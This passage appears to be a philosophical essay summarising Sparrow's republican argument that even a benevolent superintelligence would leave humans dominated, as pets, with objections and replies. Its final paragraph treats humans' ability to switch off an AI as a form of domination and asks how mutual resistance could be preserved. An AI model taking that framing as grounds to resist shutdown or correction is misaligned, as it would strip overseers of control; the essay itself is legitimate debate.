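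Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only in our interests would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. They could do neither to a superintelligent AI that didn't want them to. For Sparrow, even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us isn't enough, since we would still be at its mercy if it did. It would have to be unable to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes in its idea of what is good for us.

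Under Pettit's test, people are equals if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. In a good republic, all citizens can do this, even though some are much richer than others. Sparrow expects people to fail the test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as pets try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

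This standard may seem too strict, since nobody would call a patient under anaesthetic a slave, even though the patient is completely at the surgeon's mercy. The republican reply is that the law can punish a surgeon who abuses that power. Other AIs could perhaps restrain a powerful AI in the same way, but people would then be free only if they had some power over those AIs, such as by contributing something the AIs couldn't do without. Otherwise people would depend on the goodwill of several superiors instead of one.

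Someone could also accept Sparrow's account of freedom and still think the trade worthwhile. A friendly superintelligence might cure most diseases and end poverty, and many people would give up a great deal for that. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants people to recognise what they would lose.

If Sparrow is right, alignment can keep people well off even if they have no leverage over AI, but it cannot keep them equal to it. An AI that gave human welfare almost all the weight in its decisions would treat people very well, but they would have no say if it stopped doing so. Equal legal rights would not change this if the AI could ignore the courts.

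By the same reasoning, people would dominate an AI they could switch off whenever they liked, however well they treated it. Equality in the republican sense would require each side to be able to resist the other. People and AI might have that balance for a while, but if AI capability kept rising, they would need a way to preserve it that didn't depend on the AI's consent.
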